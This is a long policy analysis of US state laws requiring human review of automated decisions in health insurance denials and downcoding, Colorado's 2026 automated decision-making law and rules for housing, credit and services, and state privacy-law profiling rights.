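
Nebraska, Iowa and Washington specify both who must decide and how far the insurer may rely on AI. Nebraska requires a physician with suitable training to make every denial of prior authorization. If a physical therapist or other non-physician requests the care, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty may decide instead. An "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" may not be the sole basis for a denial.

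Nebraska also bars review agents from earning money according to how many requests they deny, and from rewarding or punishing individual reviewers on that basis. This directly addresses one reason a reviewer might agree too readily with the software. But an agent can still pay reviewers by the number of cases they finish, and the quickest way to finish a case may be to accept whatever the software recommends.

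The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) allows AI to do an "initial review" but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. Downgrading includes moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue, which a patient may experience as a denial. From January 2027, a physician who refuses another physician's request must practise in the same or a similar specialty and be trained to treat the condition. The reviewer must sign a statement of specific reasons, and the insurer must attest to the reviewer's qualifications. The requesting physician can ask for a consultation, which must take place within seven business days.

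The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) passed both chambers with no votes against it. It requires a licensed clinician to review the same three things as California does. According to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), Orwall said that "only physicians" should have the power to deny care. The statute, however, also accepts other licensed health professionals acting within their scope of practice.

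Washington limits its definition of AI to machine learning and related techniques. A separate sentence, which covers simpler programs, lets insurers use algorithms to approve requests but not to deny care "without human review". Larger insurers must also report each year the percentage of their denials that AI "aided".

### A clinician who only takes part

Georgia's bill originally used "sole basis" wording (Georgia General Assembly, *S. B. 444*). The version that passed bars AI from issuing a denial until a qualified reviewer "conducts a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates", and AI may not "supersede" that peer's judgment (Georgia General Assembly, *Senate Bill 444*, 2026).

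The act requires the peer to participate but does not say how, or list any evidence the peer must read. This is weaker than RISE Health's summary, which says that a licensed provider must review and approve each denial. The software cannot overrule a peer who concludes that the care is necessary, but this limit has no effect if the peer has only glanced at a summary and formed no real view.

Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, the retired orthopaedic surgeon who sponsored the bill, told WSB-TV that a human should review the information "before they turn you down". A drafter who wants that result should require the clinical peer to make the decision.

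Alabama's SB 63 requires that a physician or other health care professional always make the determination and weigh any AI recommendation against the patient's circumstances, according to *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (Dankwa, 2026). Colorado's HB 1139 requires a qualified professional to review a medical-necessity denial before it goes out, according to RISE Health.

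### Cutting a claim to a lower-paid code

Indiana and Illinois regulate downcoding, in which an insurer changes the code on a bill and pays less. A doctor might bill for a long, complex visit and receive payment for a short one. The patient has already had the care, so the doctor usually bears the loss.

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) prohibits insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless someone has reviewed the patient's medical record. The statute requires only that the reviewer be "an employee or contractor of the insurer", which could include a clerk, although RISE Health says the reviewer must be a health care professional. Unlike Georgia's law, the act specifies which document the reviewer must examine.

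Indiana also requires a person to check claims that doctors submit with the help of AI. This is fair, since software that inflates bills is as much of a problem as software that cuts them. Doctors may also appeal similar downcoded claims in batches. This suits cuts made in bulk, because a doctor might not find it worthwhile to dispute hundreds of small ones individually.

Illinois's Transparency in Downcoding Act goes further, requiring a person to make or review every downcoding decision under the American Medical Association's coding guidelines, according to *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026) from HCC Buddy, a trade publication for medical coders.

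### When the laws take effect

By December 2026, some of these laws had been in force for more than a year, while others had not yet taken effect. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* gives California's date, and the Maryland General Assembly gives the date for HB 820. RISE Health gives the dates for Alabama, Colorado, Illinois and Maryland's HB 1563, and the first of Iowa's two dates.

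| State and law | Human role or related duty | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Competent clinician decides after considering three kinds of evidence | 1 January 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | 1 October 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Physician decides; AI not the sole basis | 1 January 2026 |
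| Maryland HB 1563 | Regulator may investigate rises in denials | 1 June 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Clinician decides after considering three kinds of evidence | 11 June 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director reviews each denial individually | After 30 June 2026 |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Employee or contractor reads the record before downcoding | 1 July 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | AI not the sole basis; later, a reviewer in the same or a similar specialty | 1 July 2026; specialty rule 1 January 2027 |
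| Alabama SB 63 | Physician or other professional decides | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1139 | Qualified professional reviews each denial | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | Clinical peer participates in the review | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | Reviewer uses independent medical judgment | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3114 | Person makes or reviews each downcoding | 1 January 2028 |

Other states considered similar bills. According to the National Law Review, Pennsylvania's House tabled its bill in May 2026, Oklahoma's bill was still pending in July, and bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana died. The North Carolina General Assembly has considered H565, which would stop insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial.

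### "Not the sole basis" or "a clinician must decide"

Texas and Georgia both started with a ban on denials based solely on AI, which an insurer can satisfy with almost any second ground, and both later replaced it. Nebraska and Iowa kept the ban but added a requirement that a clinician make the decision. Where both rules apply, the clinician requirement provides nearly all the protection.

The two rules don't always apply together. Nebraska's clinician rule covers only prior authorization, so if an insurer refuses to pay a bill after treatment, the AI clause may still apply, but the act does not require a physician to make the decision. Iowa's AI clause took effect in July 2026, but its specialty rule starts in January 2027. For the six months in between, the act does not specify who must make the decision.

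"A clinician must decide" is the better rule because a regulator can check who signed. But Cigna's doctors would have met it, since they were clinicians and they signed, so the law also needs to describe the review itself. California and Washington list the evidence to be reviewed, while Arizona requires individual attention and independent judgment. These approaches would work well together, because a doctor can review all the evidence and still defer to the software, or use independent judgment on an incomplete record.

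Dankwa notes that Oklahoma's pending bill would require a qualified person to review each decision, but would not require independent judgment or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI's output.

### Any clinician or one in the same specialty

Suppose a rheumatologist asks for an expensive arthritis drug for a patient with liver disease, and the software recommends a cheaper one first. A reviewer trained in rheumatology is more likely to notice that the liver disease makes the cheaper drug unsafe, and may be more willing to disagree with the software. A dermatologist or general surgeon is also licensed and could read the same file, but might not know what to look for.

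Requiring a specialist costs more, and a rare specialty may have too few reviewers to meet a 72-hour deadline. The insurer might then approve the request or stop requiring authorization for that treatment, which would suit patients. Or it might hire a few specialists and give each of them too many cases, and a specialist who spends thirty seconds on a case will probably review it less well than a generalist who spends ten minutes.

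Iowa's rule applies to both first denials and appeals. Nebraska accepts any physician with appropriate training for the first decision, but on appeal requires one who has the same or a similar specialty or has experience treating the condition. This approach uses fewer specialists, but only patients who appeal benefit from the stricter standard. California requires competence in the specific clinical issues, which is a reasonable middle course for first decisions. Adding Iowa's written attestation would strengthen California's rule, because otherwise the insurer judges its own reviewers' competence without explaining its judgment to anyone.

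### Approvals by software, denials by people

Washington expressly lets algorithms approve requests, and most of the other laws do not restrict automated approvals. This makes sense because a patient gains nothing by waiting for a doctor to agree to a scan that software can approve in seconds. Automating routine approvals also leaves doctors more time for doubtful cases.

But if software approves everything that meets the criteria, reviewers can infer that it found something wrong with each file they receive. This could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Hiding the software's recommendation would not help much, because reviewers would still know why they were sent the file. An insurer could test for this bias by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved and seeing whether reviewers notice that they meet the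 criteria.

The insurer also controls how many requests the software approves, and therefore how many go to a clinician. A reviewer who receives 48 files in an eight-hour day has ten minutes for each. If the insurer tightens the software's criteria and the number of files doubles, the reviewer has five minutes. Every denial still has a clinician's name on it, but the review is much worse. Maryland might eventually detect this through its power to investigate rises in denials. A regulator would find it sooner by asking insurers what share of requests the software approves and how many files each reviewer handles.

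### Rapid sign-off and the records that would show it

If a law requiring a clinician to decide fails, the most likely reason is that, as with PxDx, a qualified person approves the software's denials too quickly to have read them. The patient who receives the denial letter cannot tell whether the doctor took ten minutes or one second to decide.

None of the statutory provisions described above requires insurers to record how long a review took. Washington's annual figure for denials that AI "aided" does not measure how carefully reviewers worked. An insurer could report 90% and have excellent reviewers, or report 5% because it defines "aided" narrowly. Washington also collects data on denials that insurers reverse on appeal, but by type of treatment rather than by whether AI was involved. If the data also showed AI involvement, the state could compare reversals of denials made with and without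 AI.

Iowa's signed reasons are more informative, provided that reviewers write them. Software can produce a specific and plausible reason for every denial, and a reviewer can sign it without reading it. Pennsylvania's bill would require the reviewer to document an assessment of the patient's records before any decision. Louisiana's failed bill would have required a physician to review all the medical records and sign each denial. Both bills, which Dankwa describes, address this problem more directly than a rule about who decides.

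To detect rapid sign-off, a regulator would want the insurer's system to log:

- when the reviewer opened the request, and which medical records they opened
- when they decided, and whether they decided other cases in the same action
- what the software recommended, and whether the reviewer saw it first
- the reviewer's reason, in their own words, with the facts from the record that support it
- how many cases each reviewer handled per hour, and how often they rejected the software's recommendation

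Such a log would have exposed a 1.2-second average immediately. Keeping one would also take little extra work, since software that sends files to reviewers usually records most of these times already. California, Texas, Nebraska and Washington give regulators some power to audit insurers' use of these tools, and requiring logs would give auditors records to examine.

Recorded review times can mislead. A reviewer can leave a file open during lunch, and some quick denials are correct, such as when the criteria require a test the patient has not had. A minimum time per case would be a mistake, because reviewers would wait for it to pass. A better rule would treat very fast decisions, batch decisions and a near-total absence of disagreement as reasons for the regulator to have independent clinicians decide a sample of the files again.

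### Claims on homes, cars and other property

The health insurance statutes above do not cover property or auto claims. Florida came close to adopting a broader rule with House Bill 527, which would have allowed AI in claims processing only as an assistive tool and prohibited insurers from paying or denying a claim based solely on its output. The bill died in the Rules Committee in March 2026, according to Dankwa.

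Young (2026) explains in *AI and Insurance Claims* that Colorado's SB 21-169 already applies to "any insurance practice". It prohibits unfair discrimination by algorithms that use outside consumer data and requires insurers to manage that risk, but Young describes no duty to have a person review a claim. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions covers insurance claims. Once it applies, a driver whose insurer used software to refuse a claim may be able to ask for a person to reconsider it, unless the refusal falls under the exclusion for fraud prevention.

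A rule for property claims could not simply copy the health laws, since no single licensed profession decides whether a storm or old age damaged a roof. The closest equivalent to a clinician would be a trained claims adjuster, who would have to review the photographs, the repair estimate and the policyholder's account before refusing to pay.

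## Colorado's right to human review after a refusal in housing, credit and services

From 1 January 2027, Colorado gives people who are refused an apartment, a loan or a store card the right to ask for human review if software materially influenced the refusal. This review happens after the company has refused, whereas the health insurance laws require a doctor to make each refusal. A legislature cannot copy that requirement here because no licensed profession makes these decisions.

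### The 2024 act and its replacement

Colorado's legislature first acted in 2024 with SB 24-205. That act aimed to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It also let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible.

The 2024 act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. The 2024 act had been due to start on 30 June, according to RMAI, a trade association for the debt collection industry.

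The replacement dropped most of the duties that applied before anyone complained. Legislators removed several parts, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An impact assessment might have shown that a screening score undervalued every applicant with a housing voucher. Without one, a landlord may learn of the problem only when several applicants ask for review and someone notices that their complaints are similar.

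The 2026 law keeps the right to human review, but requires companies to offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable" rather than whenever it is technically feasible, as the 2024 act did. Having a person read a file is nearly always feasible, so the old limit would have excused few companies. The new one lets a company argue that a review costs too much. In return, the 2026 law defines meaningful review, which the 2024 act did not.

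The statute leaves many details to the Attorney General's rules. The state's Department of Law published a first draft in August 2026, revised it in October and adopted a final version on 19 November. The adopted rules keep the first draft's deadlines for human review and its ban on automated help with the review. The August draft contains the department's fullest explanation of how a review should work, but companies can't rely on its wording because the department revised the draft after comments.

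### From the first notice to the reply

Before a landlord uses a screening score to decide on a rental application, the landlord must give clear notice that software will play a part in the decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's enacted text, a public notice is enough if people can easily find it where they apply, such as through a link beside the form. The applicant has no right to refuse the score at this stage.

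Within thirty days of the refusal, the landlord must explain the decision, the software's role and the applicant's rights in plain language. The landlord must also give the applicant a simple way to find out the software's name, version and developer, what personal data it used and where that data came from. The statute does not expressly require the landlord to give reasons for the refusal.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added that requirement. A landlord could not cite only "internal standards or policies" as the reason for a refusal, but could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment. If a risk score was a main reason, the landlord would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. If the application was incomplete, the landlord would have to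 say what was missing.

Under the same draft, a company that cannot explain how its software influenced a decision does not comply. The property manager who wrote that staff did not know why SafeRent's software had turned applicants down would have had trouble meeting this requirement. Landlords depend on vendors for this information, so the statute requires developers to supply the information deployers need for their explanations. Developers must also describe the tool's known limitations and give instructions for human review.

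The applicant can then ask how to see the personal data used in the decision and correct factual errors. This right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could correct a record that wrongly listed someone else's debt, but could not demand a higher score. The August draft did let people see their scores. It also made the applicant's word enough to show that a record was wrong if the company got the record from someone else and had no documents to support it.

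After a correction, the applicant could ask the company to redo the decision with the right data and report the result. Mary Louis complained about omissions rather than errors, so she would have needed a human review instead.

The August draft required most companies to offer at least two ways to request a review, including an online one if they had a website. The form had to leave room for applicants to explain their objection and supply evidence, and companies could not require them to create a new account. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) said the aim was to give people an "effective, non-burdensome way" to use their rights.

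The company must then reply. Under the August draft, the reply had to state whether the reviewer upheld the decision, what kind of review took place and which factors the reviewer considered. Its reasons had to address the applicant's evidence, so a general description of how the software works would not be enough.

Staney gives the deadlines in the adopted rules:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that the company uses the software | Before the software influences the decision |
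| Explanation of an adverse outcome | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer to a request for more information | 15 days after the request |
| Confirmation of a request for human review | 10 days after the request |
| Completed human review | 45 days after the request |

These deadlines are too long for many rental applicants. If the landlord takes the full 30 days to explain the refusal and the full 45 to complete the review, even an applicant who requests the review immediately waits 75 days, and by then someone else probably lives in the apartment.

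The August draft tried to limit the harm by requiring companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". This works well for a tenant whose lease is ending, because they can stay in the home until the reviewer decides. Suspending a new applicant's refusal would mean keeping an apartment empty for weeks, which few landlords would consider possible. To help applicants, a law could require a review within a few days, or require the landlord to offer the next similar apartment to anyone whose review succeeds.

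### What makes a review meaningful

Colorado's definition of human review first requires that the reviewer have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The employee who told Louis that the company could not override her screening result would not qualify as a reviewer. Even a reviewer with formal authority may hesitate to use it if a manager punishes reversals. The August draft therefore barred upper management from steering the reviewer's decision and required companies to protect reviewers from retaliation.

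The statute lets the company designate the reviewer, and nothing in the definition stops it from choosing whoever made the original decision. The August draft closed this gap by requiring, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who neither made the decision nor works under the person who did. A drafter should put this requirement in the statute itself, because people who reconsider their own refusals have already formed a view and may not want to admit a mistake. The feasibility exception is reasonable for a landlord with no staff, though such a landlord could also ask an outside property manager to do the review.

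The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The statute does not define the phrase, but it presumably means the underlying documents and facts rather than a score based on them. In a rental case, these would include pay slips, references and a record of rent payments. "Available" could mean only what the landlord already holds, but then the review would not help an applicant whose file was incomplete. The August draft used a broader meaning, since its list of records to keep counts information from the applicant as evidence available to the reviewer.

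The statute requires only that the reviewer "is trained to conduct the review". The more specific August draft would require reviewers to learn about accurate and objective decision-making, the information the software considers, and the subject matter. They would need to know enough to recognise when more evidence would help. More serious outcomes would require more expertise, so someone reviewing the loss of a home would need to know more than someone reviewing the refusal of a store card.

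The requirement that the reviewer "not default to the system output" addresses automation bias, but regulators will find it hard to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the software after reading everything reaches the same result as one who agrees without reading anything. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful but offered no similar sign for a review that upheld the decision.

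The August draft required companies to keep a record of the time of each review, the evidence available and a written justification for the result, along with the reviewer's identity, authority and training. An investigator could use these records to find reviewers who finish in seconds, if the timestamps show when each review began and ended.

Finally, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The developer can keep its source code and model weights secret. A property manager who receives only a number and an approve-or-deny label could not do a meaningful review under this definition, and would have to get more information from the vendor or use a different product.

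### Software's role in the review

The adopted rules provide that AI "may not assist" in a human review, according to Staney. Without this ban, a landlord could run each objection through a second model and have an employee sign its answer.

It is less clear whether a reviewer could use software to summarise an applicant's letter. The August ban applied to ADMT, and the statute's definition of that term excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If the adopted ban uses the same term, it may allow summaries, but the reviewer would still have to consider the primary evidence, which is the letter itself.

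The August draft also allowed a company to fix faulty software and rerun the decision as part of a review, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on automated help. The department may have meant that a person must find the fault and judge the new result, while the software only repeats its original task. A clearer rule would distinguish testing the software that made the decision from using software to evaluate the applicant's objection.

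### When a company can decline a request

The statute does not define "commercially reasonable". The adopted rules set out when a company can decline a request for review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The August draft listed seven factors to weigh together:

- the type of review the case needs
- how much harm the decision causes
- whether the harm is reversible
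- how much the primary evidence would add
- the company's size and capacity
- the extra cost of the review and whether it is technically feasible
- whether qualified reviewers are available

The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. This matters because the applicant cannot know what a review costs or how many trained employees the company has.

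The draft presumed that human review is commercially reasonable for a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The company could overcome this presumption by showing that review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The department's examples show that the presumption would cover a tenant losing a home. It might not cover someone turned down for one apartment, because a landlord could argue that the harm is neither severe nor irreversible if the applicant can look elsewhere.

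The exception for reviews that "could not change" the outcome is risky because a company often cannot know whether evidence would change a decision until someone has read it. If the company relies on the software's confidence score, the software's own output determines whether anyone reviews the decision. The exception should apply only when a fixed legal or factual requirement settles the matter, such as a programme's rule that it accepts only residents of one county.

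The statute's wording also leaves room for a partial review, because a company must provide review "to the extent" that it is commercially reasonable. An hour of an employee's time may cost more than a lender earns in a year from a credit card with a low limit, but a ten-minute check of the application may not.

### Two lease renewals and a store card

The August draft gave three examples. In the first, a property management company uses software to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income tenants who have no housing subsidy. The software considers two years of rent payments and any violations of the rental agreement. It predicts that one tenant is unlikely to pay, and the company decides not to renew the lease. The tenant requests the data, which lists violations but omits that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. The tenant asks for a human review and sends proof.

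The reviewer first has to decide what kind of review could change the outcome. The reviewer must consider the tenant's new evidence, because a check that the software worked properly would still leave out the results of the investigation. The draft presumes that this review is commercially reasonable because the tenant stands to lose a home.

In the second example, all the data is correct. The tenant has no violations and has always paid in full and on time, yet the software still predicts that the tenant is unlikely to pay. The reviewer knows how the software should work and suspects a fault, so the company has to examine the software. If it finds a fault and can fix it, it can then run the decision again. If it can't fix the fault, the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence without relying on the first decision.

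In the third example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout. Software rejects the application, and the shopper asks for a human review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the shopper's credit score was below the card's minimum, then upholds the refusal without looking into the underlying evidence.

The first tenant points to a fact the software did not have, so only new evidence can fix the decision. The shopper identifies no missing fact, and the lender has a fixed minimum credit score. Reading the rest of the application carefully would not raise the shopper's score, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the software applied the minimum correctly. The shopper also loses much less than a tenant who has to move.

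This is sensible for a store card, but it fits poorly with the statute. Colorado's definition requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence, and it makes no exception for software that works as expected. The department could reply that only the credit score was relevant to that refusal, but that holds only if the lender always enforces its minimum score and the score belongs to the right person.

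The store card example would be dangerous if landlords applied it to tenant screening. SafeRent's score may have worked as intended when Louis was refused, and a reviewer who checked only that would have upheld the refusal without considering the evidence she offered. The August draft addresses this by directing reviewers towards new evidence when the software lacked important information or the case is unusual. But the reviewer must recognise such a case, and checking only whether the software worked as intended is quicker and cheaper.

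A safer rule would always require the reviewer to read any evidence the person sends. It could also require the reviewer to check the software when the objection suggests that it malfunctioned. The duty to read evidence would add little work in the store card case, since the shopper sent none.

### Who is exempt

The 2026 law lists insurance among the subjects it covers, but a later section largely removes it. Insurers subject to SB 21-169, the state's older insurance law on algorithms, count as complying with the 2026 law "in the practice of insurance". A driver whose insurer used software to refuse a claim therefore probably cannot demand human review under the 2026 law, even though that law expressly mentions claims.

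The older insurance law does not make up for this. It addresses unfair discrimination, and the Colorado General Assembly gave the insurance commissioner new power only over notices and disclosures. An insurer outside the exemption must explain its use of software after an adverse decision. The exemption does not cover an insurer's decisions about its own employees.

Health care has a similarly broad exemption. Most of the law does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to their contractors. HIPAA covers health insurers and most hospitals and clinics. Colorado exempts a health care provider only if it operates from a location in the state, so an online clinic based elsewhere may still have to offer review.

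Colorado's separate law on medical-necessity denials, HB 26-1139, covers part of this gap, but it does not help a patient whom a hospital's software excludes from a treatment programme. Hospitals that use software to decide who gets financial assistance must tell patients how to request human review "where applicable", but the section that creates the right to review does not apply to those hospitals. To give poor patients that right, a drafter would need to create it separately.

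Lenders get much less relief. They can combine Colorado's notice with their federal one, but the borrower can still ask for human review. The August draft would let any company that must send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, including landlords and employers, combine the two. Their federal notice would replace Colorado's description of the decision, but they would have to add the information about the software and the right to review.

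The final rules also clarify which financial decisions are covered. The August draft's definition of a financial or lending service included loans, bank accounts, money transfers, check cashing and instalment plans. It did not mention debt collection, although one of the draft's examples involved a bank that used software to send a credit card debt to collections. PYMNTS reports that the adopted definition expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection. The right to request human review may therefore cover a borrower whose loan servicer uses software to refuse a change in repayment terms, as well as an applicant who is refused a loan.

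Schools covered by FERPA, the federal student records law, can use their existing correction and appeal procedures instead of building a second system if those procedures let families request corrections and reconsideration.

### Objections from businesses

Businesses objected mainly to the amount of detail in the rules and the time they had to comply. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the October draft demanded more than the statute, which the Chamber said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That account leaves out much of the statutory definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the system's output and have enough information to understand it.

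The Chamber has a better case against requirements that appear only in the rules, such as the requirement that the reviewer be independent of the original decision-maker. But the legislature instructed the Attorney General to "clarify and implement" the right to review, and without a deadline or rules about who conducts the review, that right would be easy to frustrate. A legislature can avoid a dispute over the regulator's power to add these details by putting them in the statute.

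The complaint about timing is stronger. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less to prepare once the requirements were settled. It pointed out that they would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to evidence and build systems to track their work. Business groups, including banks, raised the same concern at the end of October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department adopted the rules six weeks before the law was due to take effect.

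The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines. If the state staged the deadlines, the Chamber suggested starting with the most important duties, such as human review. Staging them this way would be a good compromise. The statute has defined meaningful human review since May, so companies could already have chosen and trained their reviewers, but they could not have finished their forms and procedures before they knew the rules. A court has paused enforcement, which gives companies some of the time they asked for.

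Lenders also objected to the law's breadth. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) argued that the law goes far beyond California's regulations and the GDPR, and gives financial services no exemption even though federal law already governs many of the same processes. Lenders do have overlapping duties to explain refusals, which Colorado's rule on combined notices addresses. But those federal laws do not require human review, so an exemption based on them would remove the new right without replacing it.

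The Chamber's remaining objections concern the data that people need to prepare a request. The October draft required companies to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers and courts. Crenshaw wanted to let companies disclose categories such as "public records" instead, because a large company may not be able to trace every source behind a vendor's data. Crenshaw also wanted companies to withhold the scores, arguing that people could use them to work out how a model operates.

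It is fair to limit how far a landlord must trace data through a vendor's suppliers. But an applicant who learns only that the data came from "public records" does not know which court to contact about an eviction record that belongs to someone else. Naming the direct supplier, which the Chamber accepted for some requests, would at least tell the applicant whom to contact first. The argument against disclosing scores is weaker for tenant screening than for fraud detection. One applicant's score reveals little about a model, and the applicant needs the score to judge whether the result makes sense.

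### Objections from consumer advocates

The privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, explains why a right to request review may not be enough. Thornhill argues that to object usefully, people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Thornhill also asks for reasons specific to each decision and records of what the reviewer actually considered.

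The lease examples support this argument. The first tenant got a review of new evidence because they obtained the data, noticed that the result of the investigation was missing, and sent proof. A tenant who wrote only "please look at this again" might have received a check of the software and the same answer. A housing group helped Monica Douglas write an appeal, but most applicants don't have one to help them.

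Reviewers cannot investigate every possible objection to every refusal, as companies could fairly point out, but they usually have the file and know what the software considers. The applicant may have neither the file nor that knowledge. A state could therefore require the reviewer to ask one or two simple questions when a request is vague, such as whether the applicant has rent records or income that the software did not consider. Either question would probably have brought up the evidence that mattered in Louis's case.

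### Housing and lending in California

California will also require some businesses to offer human review of housing and lending decisions from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that, under the state's privacy regulations, a business must let people either opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person with authority to overturn it. If a landlord offers the opt-out, a tenant who does not use it in time may have no right to appeal.

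Fewer people will be able to appeal in California than in Colorado because California has size thresholds and a narrower coverage test. For example, if a careful clerk decides a close case on the basis of a low score, the applicant can ask for a review in Colorado but has no right to opt out or appeal under California's regulations.

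## Privacy laws that let people opt out or question the result

State privacy acts mainly let people see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them, and refuse its sale or its use for targeted advertising. Profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, usually comes last on the list of uses people can refuse. In the Minnesota Attorney General's *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025), the sponsor of the state's act traces eighteen of these laws to a single framework from Washington state.

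The right to opt out was designed for advertising and doesn't transfer well to decisions. Opting out of targeted advertising just stops the ads, but an apartment applicant who opts out of profiling still needs an answer from the landlord, and the standard opt-out does not specify how the landlord should reach it.

### Using the standard opt-out

Virginia's act, in force since 1 January 2023, is typical. It covers decisions to provide or deny services such as lending, housing and insurance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*. A renter in Richmond who wants a person to assess her application has to know that the property company scores applicants, that state law lets her refuse scoring, and how to send the request. The act allows the company to make her use an existing account, but not to make her create a new one.

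A renter may never find out about the scoring. Connecticut's act has a similar opt-out but gives much more help to people who want to avoid advertising. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025), a company must conspicuously disclose targeted advertising, provide an opt-out link on its website and obey a browser signal that refuses advertising and data sales. None of these duties extends to profiling. The privacy notice must state why the company processes data and how to use the act's rights, but a renter would have to read it closely and then write to each landlord separately.

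Timing is a bigger problem. Connecticut gives a company 45 days to respond to a request, and another 45 if it needs them. The act does not expressly require a landlord to wait to score the application, so a renter who made a proper request could still receive an automated refusal before the landlord had to reply.

If the landlord honours the request, it cannot turn the renter away for making it, because Connecticut prohibits companies from denying services to people who use their rights. But the landlord can use almost any other method to decide, even a careless one.

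### Questioning a result in Minnesota

Minnesota's act, which took effect on 31 July 2025, adds rights that apply after the decision. The Minnesota Legislature's *Consumer Personal Data Rights* lets a person question the result of profiling, learn why it led to the decision and review the data behind it. If feasible, the company must also tell the person what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time.

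Suppose a large property company uses its own software to score tenants' payment records, and a manager relies on the score when refusing to renew a lease. If the tenant asks why, the company has to explain that the software counted three late payments, show the tenant those records and, if it can, say whether two late payments would have led to a renewal. If one payment was actually on time, the tenant can have the record corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

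In Minnesota, a tenant who could not opt out of profiling because a manager made the final decision can still question the result. The opt-out applies to profiling for "automated decisions", but the right to question a result applies to profiling for any decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Other states should copy this feature, since people often need an explanation most when a company says its software only gave advice.

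The right to a new decision is much narrower. It applies only if the original decision relied on inaccurate data. The act does not specify who determines this, so in practice the company will usually judge its own records. The act also does not require a person to do the re-evaluation, so the company can enter the corrected payment and run the software again.

That may be enough to fix a wrong date, but it does not help someone like Mary Louis, who complained about omissions rather than errors. If a similar case fell under Minnesota's act, the renter could learn what the score had counted and argue that it left out the important evidence, and the landlord would have to answer but would not have to reconsider the decision.

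The statute mentions only a right to "question" the outcome, but the Minnesota Attorney General's template letter goes slightly further and has the consumer "contest and request review of the outcome". A company could fairly reply that the legislature did not promise a review. Still, the letter makes the right much easier to use, because the consumer can request the reasons, the data and the advice about future applications all at once.

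The word "appeal" is misleading in the Minnesota and Connecticut laws, where it means challenging a company's refusal to act on a request, not the decision on the loan or lease. A Minnesota company has up to 90 days to answer a request, including an extension, and up to 105 more to answer an appeal. A tenant could wait more than six months to learn that the company will not explain its decision, and the company does not have to tell the tenant how to complain to the Attorney General until then.

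Minnesota's drafters also seem to have missed a privacy risk. The law lets a company refuse requests for access, correction or deletion if it cannot confirm who is asking, but it doesn't extend this to requests to question profiling, even though the right to question profiling includes seeing the data used. Connecticut's equivalent clause covers these requests too, which is safer.

Workers probably cannot use the right against their employers, because the act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, as the National Law Review notes. The sponsor, however, said the right covers access to jobs.

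### Connecticut's 2025 amendments

Connecticut originally let people opt out of profiling only for "solely" automated decisions. The legislature removed "solely" in 2025, and since 1 July 2026 the opt-out has applied to profiling for "any automated decision". The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in its *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert*, reads this as covering decisions in which humans take part. The legislature probably intended that, but it would have settled the question by removing "automated" as well. As the law stands, a company can argue that a clerk who reads the whole file has made an ordinary human decision.

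Connecticut's amendments also let people question a result, learn the reason for it and review their data. These rights resemble Minnesota's but are weaker in two ways. Connecticut grants each of them only "if feasible", whereas Minnesota applies that limit only to advice about how to get a different result. Connecticut also limits the right to a re-evaluation after a correction to decisions about housing. If a covered lender refused a borrower because of a wrong income figure, the borrower could correct the figure but could not use this clause to demand a new decision.

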